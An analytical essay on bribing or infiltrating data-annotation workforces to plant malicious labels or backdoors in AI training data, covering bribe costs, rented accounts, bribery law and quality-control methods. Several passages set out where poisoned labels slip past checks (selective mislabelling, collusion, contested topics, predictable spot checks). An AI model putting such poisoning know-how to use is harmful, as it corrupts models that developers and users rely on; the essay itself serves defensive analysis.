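Suppose that a buyer would gain $10,000 if a chatbot recommended one brand of shoes more often. The bribed worker has a 50 percent chance of doing what was agreed, the labels have a 50 percent chance of surviving the checks, and those that survive have a 20 percent chance of changing the model enough. The plan therefore has a 5 percent chance of success, so the buyer should pay at most $500 for it. If the change were worth only $400, the buyer should pay at most $20, and the annotator whose bribe price is $24 would refuse. These figures are invented, and a real buyer would also have to pay to find willing workers.

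The uncertainty therefore deters buyers with little to gain, but it doesn't protect a workforce that will accept very small bribes. Even a plan with a 5 percent chance of success can be worth trying if it takes only a few bribes of $24 each.

A bribed worker may be less than 50% likely to plant the malicious labels. Workers who intend to plant them risk losing their jobs and need at least $24 to make up for that risk, while workers who intend to take the money and label honestly risk very little and would accept almost any sum. If the buyer lowers the offer to $15 because so many workers cheat, those who would have planted the labels will refuse it, leaving only workers who plan to keep the money and label honestly.

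Asking for proof doesn't solve the problem. A picture of the screen might show which answer the worker selected, but the worker could change it before submitting, and the picture can't show what happens to the label afterwards. The vendor could also catch the worker taking or sending pictures, so the worker would want more money for the extra risk.

The buyer could instead wait for the new model and pay only if it had changed. The ransomware gang offered Tidy a deal of this kind, a share of a ransom that both sides could count. With labels, the worker might wait months and would have to trust an anonymous stranger to admit that the plan had worked. A developer also changes many other things between versions, so if a chatbot gives the answer the buyer wants 20 percent of the time before an update and 30 percent afterwards, the bribed labels may not have caused the increase.

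Payment by results works especially badly with a group. Suppose a buyer promises ten annotators $100 each if the chatbot changes, and one annotator's labels raise the chance of success from 50 to 52 percent. Mislabelling then adds only $2 to that annotator's expected payment, because the outcome depends mostly on the other nine. To raise that to $24, the buyer would have to promise each annotator $1,200. If the plan succeeds, the ten bribes cost $12,000, more than the shoe company stood to gain.

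Labels also can't be resold. Ruffalo describes how access to Coinbase's account balances gave the records a price and helped to create a black market for them. A person who claimed to be one of the Coinbase hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team only bribed the agents and gathered the data, then passed it to other people who were better at tricking customers. The groups had agreed to split the proceeds. A gang that specialised in bribing annotators would find it hard to work this way, because its customers couldn't inspect the labels, and ratings that make one chatbot more favourable to one brand of shoes are useless to almost everyone else.

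### Which buyers this favours

Governments can tolerate this uncertainty more easily than gangs can. A state that would gain the equivalent of $5 million from changing how a popular chatbot discusses a war could spend up to $250,000 on a plan with a 5 percent chance of success. It could also wait a year for the next model and try several vendors at once. Russia already hires saboteurs who often fail. But an intelligence officer may have to show superiors what the money achieved, and a stolen document is much better evidence than a small change in a chatbot's answers.

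Some criminals could test whether their bribes had worked. If bribed annotators had labelled a certain kind of fraudulent card payment as legitimate, a fraudster could try a small payment of that kind and see whether the bank let it through. Someone who had paid for a backdoor could also test it, because they would know which input was supposed to trigger it. These buyers still couldn't check the work before the model was released, or tell which annotator had earned the money, but they would learn whether to pay for more.

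A buyer would do best with help from someone inside the vendor. A dishonest reviewer or team leader who can see submitted labels could confirm that an annotator had kept the bargain, and might be able to approve the labels. In the shoe example, certainty that the annotator had complied would by itself raise the value of the labels from $500 to $1,000. Such help is plausible if the customers suing TaskUs are right that team leaders and managers took part in the Indore thefts.

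Many buyers would do better to ask annotators for secrets than for malicious labels. A developer's prompts, guidelines and unreleased model answers are valuable to its competitors, and a buyer can read them before paying. The Coinbase case is more like this kind of theft than like malicious labeling, so a vendor might expect its annotators to get offers for secrets first. An annotator who has sold secrets is also easier to blackmail into planting malicious labels later.

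Extortion might be profitable even if the malicious labels had no effect on the model. The criminals in the Coinbase case demanded $20 million to stay silent about data they had already stolen. Someone who could prove they had bribed a few annotators could make a similar demand of an AI developer, which might need weeks of work to establish that the model was unharmed.

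## Whether a bribed worker can be identified and punished

A vendor that finds planted labels can close the account that submitted them. Punishing the worker who took the bribe is harder, because it requires identifying who was using the account, then finding a law that covers the bribe and a court with jurisdiction over them.

### What vendors and developers know

The *Privacy Policy* (2025) of Scale AI, which runs the annotation platform Outlier, allows the company to collect workers' names, addresses, tax and payment details, device identifiers, selfies and pictures of identity documents. It also allows the company to measure their faces when they sign up and at regular intervals afterwards. These checks have become stricter. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), in the version that applied from July 2024, provided for proof of identity only "in certain instances" and had no rule about measuring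 faces.

On some projects the company also monitors workers' screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice from August 2026 under which Scale can take a screenshot about once a minute. It normally deletes the screenshots after seven days. They might show a worker copying answers from a chatbot, but not a briber's message on the worker's phone. If a developer noticed a strange bias in its model three months later, most of the screenshots would be gone.

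Scale may not be able to keep all these checks in Europe. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the company in four countries, objecting to the face checks, among other things (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator will take the lead (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). No regulator has ruled yet, and Scale says the claims are unfounded.

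The developer usually knows less than the vendor about who a worker is. Scale's policy allows, but does not require, the company to give customers a worker's name, location and work history. The older Outlier policy let the company share personal details with customers only to show that it had confirmed a worker's identity. A vendor that hires through a subcontractor may have to ask the subcontractor for the worker's name.

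### Accounts for sale and rent

All this information describes the person who opened the account. Briefly's *AI training is booming* cites a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content, but sellers kept advertising on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

AlgorithmWatch tested this market by posing as a buyer. A seller with a Kenyan phone number offered an Outlier account for $70, took that and another $30, and then demanded $50 more without handing over the account. Another man offered an Indian account for $25. These are only asking prices, and the first was part of a scam.

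Renting an account seems to be more reliable. AlgorithmWatch's reporters also posed as an account owner who wanted someone else to do the work for 40 percent of the pay. Six people from Kenya replied. One, Victor, said he already worked on a Canadian's account for half of what it earned, and another said he had used an Italian account until its project ended. Many such workers simply want better pay, because Outlier pays much less for the same work in poorer countries, so they have a reason to hide from the vendor even if nobody has bribed them.

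Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid workers to share, sell or buy accounts or to disguise their location, and list removal from tasks, disabled accounts and other restrictions as penalties. A man who claimed to run a team of Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the company catches some violations. But a face check shows only who was in front of the camera at that moment, so the account's owner in Canada can pass it while Victor rates the answers.

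Account trading lowers the bribe price, but scams by account sellers limit the drop. If the annotator whose bribe price is $24 could replace a banned account for $70 and start work again immediately, getting caught would cost $70 instead of $480, and the bribe price would fall to $3.50. If only one seller in four delivers, a working account costs $280 on average and the bribe price is $14.

But a worker who rents a good account may have an unusually valuable job. Suppose somebody in Nairobi works 60 hours a month on an account that pays $35 an hour, keeps half the pay, and could otherwise earn $120 a month. The account earns them $930 a month more than the alternative. Even if the account will last only one more month, the bribe price is $46.50, almost twice the original figure.

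Account renting does more to weaken legal punishment. If Victor planted malicious labels, the vendor would have the name, face and tax details of the Canadian who rented him the account. That person broke the rules by renting it out, but may not have known about a bribe and might not know Victor's real name either.

### Anonymity also hides workers from buyers

A buyer has to find the right annotators before bribing them, and the industry's secrecy makes this difficult. In October 2017, Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, for its online workers to label (The Intercept, 2019). The labels were for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in surveillance images. A Figure Eight account executive said the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military (AI Business, 2019). A hostile government would have had reason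 to corrupt those labels, but the workers couldn't have told it that they were producing them.

Suppose a buyer wants to influence one developer's project on a platform with 900,000 workers, noyb's figure for Outlier, and 5,000 of them are on the project. Only one worker in 180 is then worth bribing. If the buyer approaches workers at random and one in ten accepts, recruiting one useful annotator takes about 1,800 approaches. If one in ten of those who refuse tells the vendor, the vendor gets more than 160 reports. A buyer needs fewer approaches if they already have a contact on the project, or if they want to change how chatbots in general answer questions about a war and can use workers on other projects.

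The secrecy isn't complete. The OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox knew whose models they were training. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) discovered that a quirk of another platform, Toloka, showed which company had ordered each task. Two of the companies were Russian and supplied facial recognition software to Moscow's surveillance system. Anyone who knew where to look could find this information, but according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, workers in East Africa and South Asia had been labelling images for these companies without realising what the images were for.

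Not knowing the client can also make taking a bribe seem less wrong. Many Google employees protested against Project Maven, and the company gave up the work. Gizmodo points out that the crowd workers couldn't have joined the protest because they didn't know what they were building. For the same reason, a worker offered $20 to draw careless boxes around trucks would have seen it only as sloppy work. Telling workers what their labels are for would probably make more of them refuse bribes, but it would also help a buyer find them. I doubt anyone knows which effect is larger.

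### Joining under a false name

An adversary who can become an annotator doesn't have to bribe one, and so avoids the risk that a worker will refuse the offer, report it, or take the money and label honestly. A sensible adversary would therefore pay no more for a bribe than it would cost to become an annotator.

*Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities sell for as little as $200 on criminal marketplaces and can pass identity checks. If one in four gets an infiltrator past a vendor's checks and onto a useful project, each successful infiltrator costs $800. Bribing the annotator in the example would still be cheaper, at $48 for each worker who keeps the bargain if half of them do. But a buyer would have no reason to pay a specialist $2,000 when an infiltrator could do the same job for $800. If a vendor raised its workers' bribe prices from $800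 to $2,000, this buyer would use infiltrators instead.

Infiltrators also earn wages, so at the American median of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, one would recover the $800 in about two weeks. Infiltration then mainly requires time, because the infiltrator has to do enough good work to stay on the project.

North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get remote jobs on a large scale. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping them pose as Americans. According to the US Justice Department, she kept employers' laptops running in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. The court ordered her to pay about $177,000, roughly 1 percent of that revenue.

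Minh Phuong Vong, of Maryland, lent out his identity, much as account owners do on Outlier. He got jobs at 13 American companies and let somebody in China do the work. The companies paid more than $970,000, and Vong got 15 months in prison. OpenAI describes another remote-job scheme, in which the organisers used ChatGPT to produce résumés for false personas. They also used it to write recruitment material aimed at contractors and at Americans who would receive company laptops.

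These infiltrators mostly wanted salaries, and none of the cases involved planted labels. They also worked mainly in software, where companies usually interview applicants before hiring them. A platform that signs up hundreds of thousands of annotators through an automated process has fewer chances to notice a suspicious applicant. However, an infiltrator starts in a junior role, and one who wanted to corrupt a grading checklist might have to wait months for a position that a bribed team leader already holds.

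The prosecutions mostly reached helpers in the United States. In December 2024, American prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme they said had earned at least $88 million in about six years. The United States has no extradition treaty with North Korea, so the charges do little to deter anyone who stays there.

### Whether the bribe is a crime

Many anti-corruption laws apply only to bribes paid to officials. Whether a bribed annotator has committed a specific bribery offence depends on the country.

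| Country | Specific offence of bribing a private worker? | Law that prosecutors could use | Longest prison term under that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Bribery Act 2010 | 10 years |
| Kenya | Yes | Bribery Act 2016 | 10 years |
| United States | In many states | State bribery laws, or federal wire fraud | 20 years for ordinary wire fraud |
| India | No general offence | Cheating, under the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023 | 7 years |
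| Philippines | No general offence | Data interference, under the Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | 12 years |

Britain's Bribery Act covers any activity connected with a business if people expect the worker to do it in good faith or impartially. An annotator's job is to give an honest judgement, so selling a false one would very probably fall under the Act. If so, agreeing to take the money is an offence even if the worker never submits a false label. The Act can also apply to a British citizen who takes the bribe abroad.

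Kenya's law is similar but stricter in one respect, because it gives anyone in a position of authority at a private company 24 hours to report a suspected bribe to the anti-corruption commission. The maximum fine for an individual is 5 million shillings, or about $39,000, which would take one of the Kenyan men in WageIndicator's survey 16 years to earn.

The United States has no general federal law against bribing private employees. New York makes it a crime for an employee or agent to accept a benefit without the employer's consent on the understanding that it will influence their work. California has a similar law, but it doesn't apply to bribes of $250 or less, such as the $24 bribe in the example. Federal prosecutors can also treat a bribe as fraud if it deprives an employer of a worker's honest services and the scheme uses electronic communications. Muhammad Fahd, who bribed the AT&T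 workers, pleaded guilty to a wire fraud conspiracy.

India's Prevention of Corruption Act and the bribery articles in the Philippine Revised Penal Code deal with public servants, so prosecutors would need another charge against a private annotator. In India, they could argue that the annotator cheated the vendor by taking wages for knowingly false ratings. India's Information Technology Act also punishes people who dishonestly reduce the value of computer data without the owner's permission. The Philippine cybercrime law covers people who alter or damage data "without right". A defence lawyer could reply that the annotator was entering labels, which the vendor had permitted.

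In Britain or Kenya, a prosecutor might need only a message offering money for false ratings and a record of the payment. In India or the Philippines, the prosecutor would probably also have to show that the labels were dishonest or did some damage, which is difficult when the labels are preferences with no correct answer. The arrest in the Coinbase case shows that Indian police do pursue outsourced staff, but copied customer records are much easier to recognise than insincere ratings.

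Many annotators are independent contractors, which causes another difficulty in the United States, where prosecuting a bribe as fraud depends on a duty of loyalty. Employees owe that duty to their employer, but it's less clear that a person who rates answers from home for several platforms owes it to any of them. Outlier requires its workers to describe themselves as contractors, which may save it money on benefits but make it harder to accuse a worker of disloyalty. The British and Kenyan laws avoid this problem because they cover business activities in general, not only employment.

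### Who could sue, and who would want to

A vendor that hires a worker directly could sue the worker for breach of contract. But the developer suffers most of the harm, and it usually has a contract only with the vendor. If a subcontractor hires the worker, the vendor may not have a contract with the worker either. Each company can then most easily sue the next one down the chain, and the last company would probably recover little from a worker who earns $200 a month.

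A developer would therefore probably sue the vendor. The developer would have to show that bribed labels had reached its model and estimate the damage, which might mean retraining the model without those labels. The Coinbase customers are likewise suing TaskUs, a large company, because the agents who sold their data could never repay the losses.

Subcontracting makes it less clear who should act. *Informality, Accountability, and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa* found that complicated outsourcing chains obscure who is responsible for abuses of workers, according to the Global Fairness Initiative's *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026). Silva reports that Google and Meta have denied in court that they are responsible as employers of data workers, and have pointed to their vendors. These disputes are about the treatment of workers,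 but the same chain would separate a developer from the evidence it needed after a bribe.

Vendors also have a strong reason to keep quiet about bribery. Silva found that a single client can account for between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. Google had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue before ending its contract with the vendor in 2024. Such a vendor might rather close a bribed worker's account for "poor quality" than call the police and explain to its biggest client what had happened. Removal is already the usual punishment for breaking the rules. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to do a task, but it didn't mention suing them.

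Extradition is possible in principle. The United States has extradition treaties with Britain, Kenya, India and the Philippines, and Hong Kong sent Fahd to Seattle in 2019 to face charges. But his crime was far larger, and no government is likely to spend years extraditing an annotator for taking a few hundred dollars to falsify some ratings. The person who organised the bribes would be a more plausible target, unless that person works for a government that protects its agents.

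### What the law adds to the price

The law enters the bribe formula only through F, the expected legal penalty for a worker whom the vendor has caught. Suppose that:

- the evidence shows who was really using the account in half of all cases;
- the vendor reports one such case in five;
- the authorities prosecute one reported case in ten;
- half of the prosecutions end in conviction.

A caught worker's chance of being punished is then 0.5 percent. If the punishment is as bad as losing $40,000, the expected penalty once caught, F, is $200. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the law adds $10 to the original price of $24. These numbers are invented, but the table shows which changes would matter most.

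| Change | F | Bribe price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $34 |
| Punishment is twice as bad | $400 | $44 |
| Vendor reports every case | $1,000 | $74 |
| Detection probability is 50 percent | $200 | $340 |
| Vendor reports every case and detection probability is 50 percent | $1,000 | $740 |

Doubling the sentence raises the price of bribing a worker by only $10, while persuading the vendor to report every case raises it by $40. A new bribery offence in India or the Philippines might help mainly by making prosecutors more willing to take a case and more likely to win it.

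Workers respond to the risk of punishment as they see it, which may be very different from the actual risk. There is no known prosecution of an annotator for planting malicious labels, so many may never have considered the possibility. Others might greatly overestimate the risk, particularly if they have reason to fear the police.

### Whether workers abroad are riskier

Some companies have treated a worker's country as a sign of trouble. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an Inc. magazine report about a project that Scale ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. So many contributors submitted gibberish and chatbot-written answers that memos called for rejecting or removing people from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A former manager said there had been no background checks. Scale said the report was full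 of inaccuracies and that the company had removed spam before anything reached customers. Even if the report is accurate, it describes people cheating for pay, which is poor evidence about who would take a bribe.

The legal comparison only weakly supports the idea that foreign workers are riskier. Kenya has a clearer law against this kind of bribery than the United States does. American authorities can more easily arrest somebody in Ohio than in Manila, but this affects the price of a bribe only through F. If F were $1,000 for an American and zero for a Filipino, bribing the American would cost $50 more at a 5 percent detection probability. The difference in pay affects the price far more, as the upper limits calculated earlier for Kenyan and American workers show.

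Many people in the United States have taken money to betray an employer, including the AT&T workers, the Twitter manager and many of the spies in Herbig's study. Chapman and Vong worked from their own homes to help foreigners deceive American companies. These cases show that living within reach of the police doesn't stop everyone, but they can't show that Americans are as easy to bribe as anyone else, because American prosecutors investigate more such cases and publish the results.

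A bribed worker who lives in a country that would prosecute them can still leave before the police arrest them. American prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up users' private information for Saudi Arabia. He flew there in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and so avoided the trial that his colleague faced.

Blocking whole countries can make workers harder to identify. Scale's platform Remotasks closed in Kenya in March 2024, which AlgorithmWatch suggests may be why so many people seeking rented accounts were Kenyan. Some workers excluded from Google's project reportedly returned using a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location. A Kenyan who works through a Canadian's account hides from the vendor both their real name and their address in Kenya, which has a strict bribery law.

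## How quality control detects deliberate mislabelling

A vendor has to notice planted labels before it can blame anyone for them. Its usual quality checks mainly catch people who are careless, confused or pretending to work. A bribed annotator is harder to catch because most of their work may be good.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose right answer the vendor already knows, mixed in with ordinary work. An annotator who clicks at random will fail about half of two-choice gold questions, so a few dozen are enough to expose them.

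Planted labels are rarer than random clicks. Suppose that a share g of all items are gold questions and that the annotator deliberately mislabels a share q of all items without knowing which are gold. The chance that any one item is both is gq. The chance that it isn't is 1 − gq, and the chance of getting through N items without any overlap is (1 − gq)^N. So the chance that at least one planted label falls on a gold question is

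1 − (1 − gq)^N.

If 5 percent of items are gold questions and the annotator mislabels 2 percent of 1,000 items, the chance is about 63 percent.

| Change to the example | Chance that a gold question exposes a planted label |
|---|---|
| None | 63 percent |
| The annotator labels 300 items | 26 percent |
| Gold questions are 1 percent of items | 18 percent |
| Gold questions are 10 percent of items | 86 percent |
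| No gold questions cover the affected subject | Zero |

The formula assumes that gold questions cover the affected subject as thoroughly as everything else. If someone bribes an annotator to mislabel items about one war, and all the gold questions are about grammar and arithmetic, even a thousand of them will not detect the mislabelling.

One wrong answer also doesn't prove intent. Suppose honest annotators get 5 percent of gold questions wrong. Over 50 gold questions, 92 percent of them will make at least one mistake, so a vendor that dismissed people for a single error would dismiss almost everyone. If it dismisses only those with six or more errors, it removes about 4 percent of honest annotators and about 13 percent of bribed ones. Taking the bribe therefore raises the risk of dismissal by nine percentage points. For the annotator in the earlier example, with $480 of job rent, the bribe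 price is then about $44. It would be about $300 if the vendor could recognise every planted label that fell on a gold question and never dismissed anyone for an honest mistake.

For preference labels, the vendor first has to find questions that have a right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. They selected the comparisons on which a reward model had the highest confidence. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90 percent of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence.

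They then tested 90 annotators on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They compared disguised gold questions, chosen this way, with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first answer. Doing well on the disguised questions was a better sign that someone was labelling the other items accurately.

This method might work less well against bribery than against carelessness. It leaves out contested comparisons because their answers aren't certain. A briber would probably care about a contested subject, so the method could miss the labels they paid for.

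Annotators can also adjust their effort to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a worker who earns a bonus for passing and therefore works just hard enough to pass. In their model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Increasing the number of gold questions from 100 to 400 cuts that loss by only a little more than half.

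### Asking several people

A vendor can also have several annotators label the same item and keep the majority's answer. A single bribed annotator is then outvoted if the others agree, so a briber would have to bribe more people. But if four honest annotators split two against two, a fifth who has taken a bribe decides the result.

Honest annotators often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. Agreement is higher when people choose the better of two answers. In *TaP* (2025), people making this choice on 300 prompts agreed almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the usual 60 to 75 percent.

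Vendors can use such comparisons to give each annotator an agreement score. Suppose an honest annotator agrees with a colleague on 75 percent of two-choice items. Reversing an answer lowers the chance of agreement on that item to 25 percent. If the annotator reverses 20 of 1,000 answers, the score falls from 75 to 74 percent. Chance alone often moves an honest annotator's score by more than one percentage point.

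The same 20 labels would stand out if the vendor calculated a separate score for the affected subject. The annotator would agree with the colleague on about five of the 20 items, where an honest annotator would agree on about 15. If honest disagreements were purely random, an honest annotator would score that low about four times in a million. But honest people with unusual tastes also repeatedly disagree with colleagues on the same subject, so a low score is a good reason to look more closely, not to dismiss someone.

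People also disagree about safety, where a malicious label could do the most harm. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), AI models labelled chatbot answers from the BeaverTails dataset as safe or unsafe, and each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers. According to the paper, people are likely to disagree more, and an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset.

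Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked, so some labels may not express a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so a vendor can't assume that honest noise cancels out and that any remaining slant is sabotage.

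*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may systematically change the labels people give. If a tired team started choosing whichever answer was shorter, its labels would all be biased in the same direction, as they might be if someone had bribed the whole team.

A vendor can avoid comparing people with different tastes by asking one annotator the same question twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how often the two answers should match. If the annotator is careful on a share η of items and guesses on the rest, the chance of a match is

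1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. With δ at 0.1, someone who is always careful matches 95 percent of the time and someone who always guesses matches 50 percent of the time.

Checking for consistency is a good way to detect guessing but a poor way to detect bribery, because a bribed annotator who always favours the same side of a dispute may be just as consistent as an honest one. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't assume bad intentions, and mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for bad labels.

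### Reviewers

Reviewers can look for things that automatic checks miss, but they also disagree with honest annotators. If three-quarters of people would prefer answer A to answer B, a careful annotator and a careful reviewer, chosen at random, will agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If the annotator tossed a coin instead, they would agree 50 percent of the time, which isn't much less.

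The reviewer therefore has to check many labels before judging anyone. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues studied, telling a fully careful annotator from a less careful one would take 100 to 500 labels, even under optimistic assumptions. They point out that a company able to pay experts to check hundreds of labels per annotator every week could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

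Reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work rely mostly on their own judgement. According to the internal documents Cox obtained, they are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly. They look for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. One contractor said that people often post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether AI wrote it, and that the answer is usually yes.

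Most of these clues come from written text, but a preference label may be a single click. Reviewers have more evidence when annotators must also explain their choices, as on Project Lily, though annotators can give plausible explanations for insincere choices.

AI reviewers can check every label cheaply. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, and agreement between a model and a person reached 90 percent. But *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* found that how often an AI judge matched the most common human answer depended heavily on how much the humans agreed. AI reviewers would therefore help least on contested items, where malicious labels are hardest to recognise.

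### Estimating reliability without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene studied errors in patient records, but their method also works for other labels.

Quality control can start by taking the majority's answers as correct. It then measures how often each annotator departs from those answers, gives more weight to the annotators who seem most accurate, and works out the answers again. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

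Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The first annotator's choice multiplies the odds of A by 9 (90/10). Each of the other two choices divides them by 1.5 (60/40), which leaves odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A, even though most of the annotators chose B.

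The method can even use labels from an annotator who consistently gives wrong answers on purpose. If most annotators are honest, it can detect that someone answers 90 percent of two-choice questions incorrectly. Reversing that person's answers makes 90 percent of them correct.

Selective sabotage is harder to detect. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes annotators behave consistently and make errors independently. An annotator who is normally 90 percent accurate but is bribed to reverse their answers on 2 percent of items is still about 88 percent accurate overall. Because the rest of their work is good, the method would give the planted labels almost as much weight as an honest annotator's.

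Collusion violates the second assumption. If several annotators give the same wrong answer, the method may treat that answer as correct and rate the honest annotators as unreliable. Preference labels are also a problem because the method estimates errors against a right answer, which a preference may not have.

### Methods designed for dishonest workers

Peer prediction pays workers for answers that help predict what others say about the same item, so it doesn't need an answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2005) and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) among the designers of contracts that compare annotators with one another.

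If workers are paid for agreement alone, they can all earn the full bonus by approving everything. One solution is to take the rate at which two workers' answers match on shared items and subtract the rate at which their answers match on unrelated items. Suppose that 80 percent of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. Two workers who approve everything match on 100 percent of both shared and unrelated items, so they score zero. Two perfectly accurate workers also match on every shared item, but on only 68 percent of unrelated ones (0.8² + 0.2²), so they score 32 points.

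This rewards honesty only if the other workers are also honest and don't coordinate. Workers who secretly follow a common rule can predict one another's answers at least as well as honest workers can. A bribe can also easily exceed the bonus. In this example, an accurate worker who mislabels 2 percent of items loses about two of the 32 points, or about $1.25 if the full bonus is $20 a month.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) allows for collusion. In its model, workers rate randomly assigned items, and a manager wants to pick out the best ones. At least a share α of the workers are reliable, and they don't have to be a majority. The others can do anything, including working together with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave.

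The method looks for large groups of workers whose ratings follow the same pattern. Reliable workers roughly agree on which items are better, so they form one such group. If a quarter of the workers are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size. The manager then rates some random items to find out which group to trust. Without the manager's ratings, a dishonest majority could be indistinguishable from a group of honest people with different tastes.

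With at least 99 percent probability, the average quality of the selected items falls short of the best possible selection by no more than ε. For this, each worker has to rate a number of items proportional to

1 / (βα³ε⁴),

where β is the share of items the manager wants to keep. The number doesn't grow with the size of the workforce, so the method could in principle cover a very large project.

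The number of ratings required from each worker may still be far too large. Suppose that 80 percent of workers are reliable, the manager wants to keep half the items, and the permitted shortfall is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each worker would then need to do about 39,000 ratings, ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. At ten minutes each, that would take a full-time worker more than three years. On the same basis, the manager would need to rate only hundreds of items. Steinhardt and colleagues think workers could probably do fewer ratings than their theorem requires.

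The guarantee also depends on defining reliable workers as those who make independent errors and broadly share the manager's view of which items are better. On a contested subject, honest people may split into two camps, and the manager would keep the one that shares the manager's opinions.

The guarantee also covers only average quality. If bribed workers filled 2 percent of the selection with worthless items, the average would fall by at most 0.02, well within the permitted shortfall of 0.1. Reducing the permitted shortfall to 0.02 would require 625 times as many ratings.

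### What happened when auditors checked roads

Even an imperfect check can change people's behaviour if they fear it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken's team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction. He compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

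The threat of an audit seems to explain most of the fall in theft described earlier. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction had no less theft than those they visited only afterwards.

Villages cheated mostly on whatever was hardest to check. They reported roughly correct prices, which an auditor could easily look up, but exaggerated the quantities. When audits became certain, officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Similarly, if a vendor audits only ratings, dishonest annotators might falsify comments or checklists instead.

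Audits had the largest effect where village heads faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent. These officials had something to lose soon if villagers heard about a bad audit, unlike an annotator whose contract is about to end.

Asking villagers to keep watch worked less well. Invitations raised attendance at public meetings about the projects by about 40 percent but had little effect on total missing spending. They did reduce missing wages, probably because villagers had a personal interest in getting paid. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them without involving village officials. An annotation vendor that collects reports of bribery through team leaders could have the same problem if the team leaders are involved in the bribery, as the customers suing TaskUs allege they were in Indore.

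Warnings may work even without a visit. In *Guardians of Accountability*, Lagunes (2017) studied 200 district governments in Peru. Half received letters saying that a civil society group, supported by the national audit agency, was monitoring a particular building project. A later letter listed irregularities the group had found, which showed that the monitoring was real. The monitored projects cost about 51 percent less, a saving of roughly $75,000 each, with no sign of delay. However, the result was only weakly significant, so the true effect may be much smaller.

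Annotation vendors can copy the audit warnings in Olken's road study more easily than its measurements. Olken's engineers could dig up a road and find too little gravel, but a vendor can't check a preference label against physical evidence.

### How closely vendors look

Some vendors seem to miss even very bad work. According to an Inc. report relayed by Futurism, Scale AI's project for Google was supposed to use experts in relevant fields, but many of the contributors who submitted gibberish still got paid. Scale disputes the report. If it is right, the same checks would probably not have caught a bribed annotator who did good work on most items.

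Some Chinese suppliers reportedly take care only with the data they expect buyers to check. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the business news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) that relies on another Chinese outlet's reporting, describes an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions and answers. The AI developer budgeted 50 yuan (about $7) per item, but after several layers of subcontractors took their cut, the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Buyers usually check only 3 to 5 percent of the data, so the contractors carefully prepared the first 5 percent and used scripts to pad out the rest.

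A random check of 5 percent of the labels has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of 20 planted labels. If the supplier knows which 5 percent the buyer will check, the buyer learns nothing about the other 95 percent.

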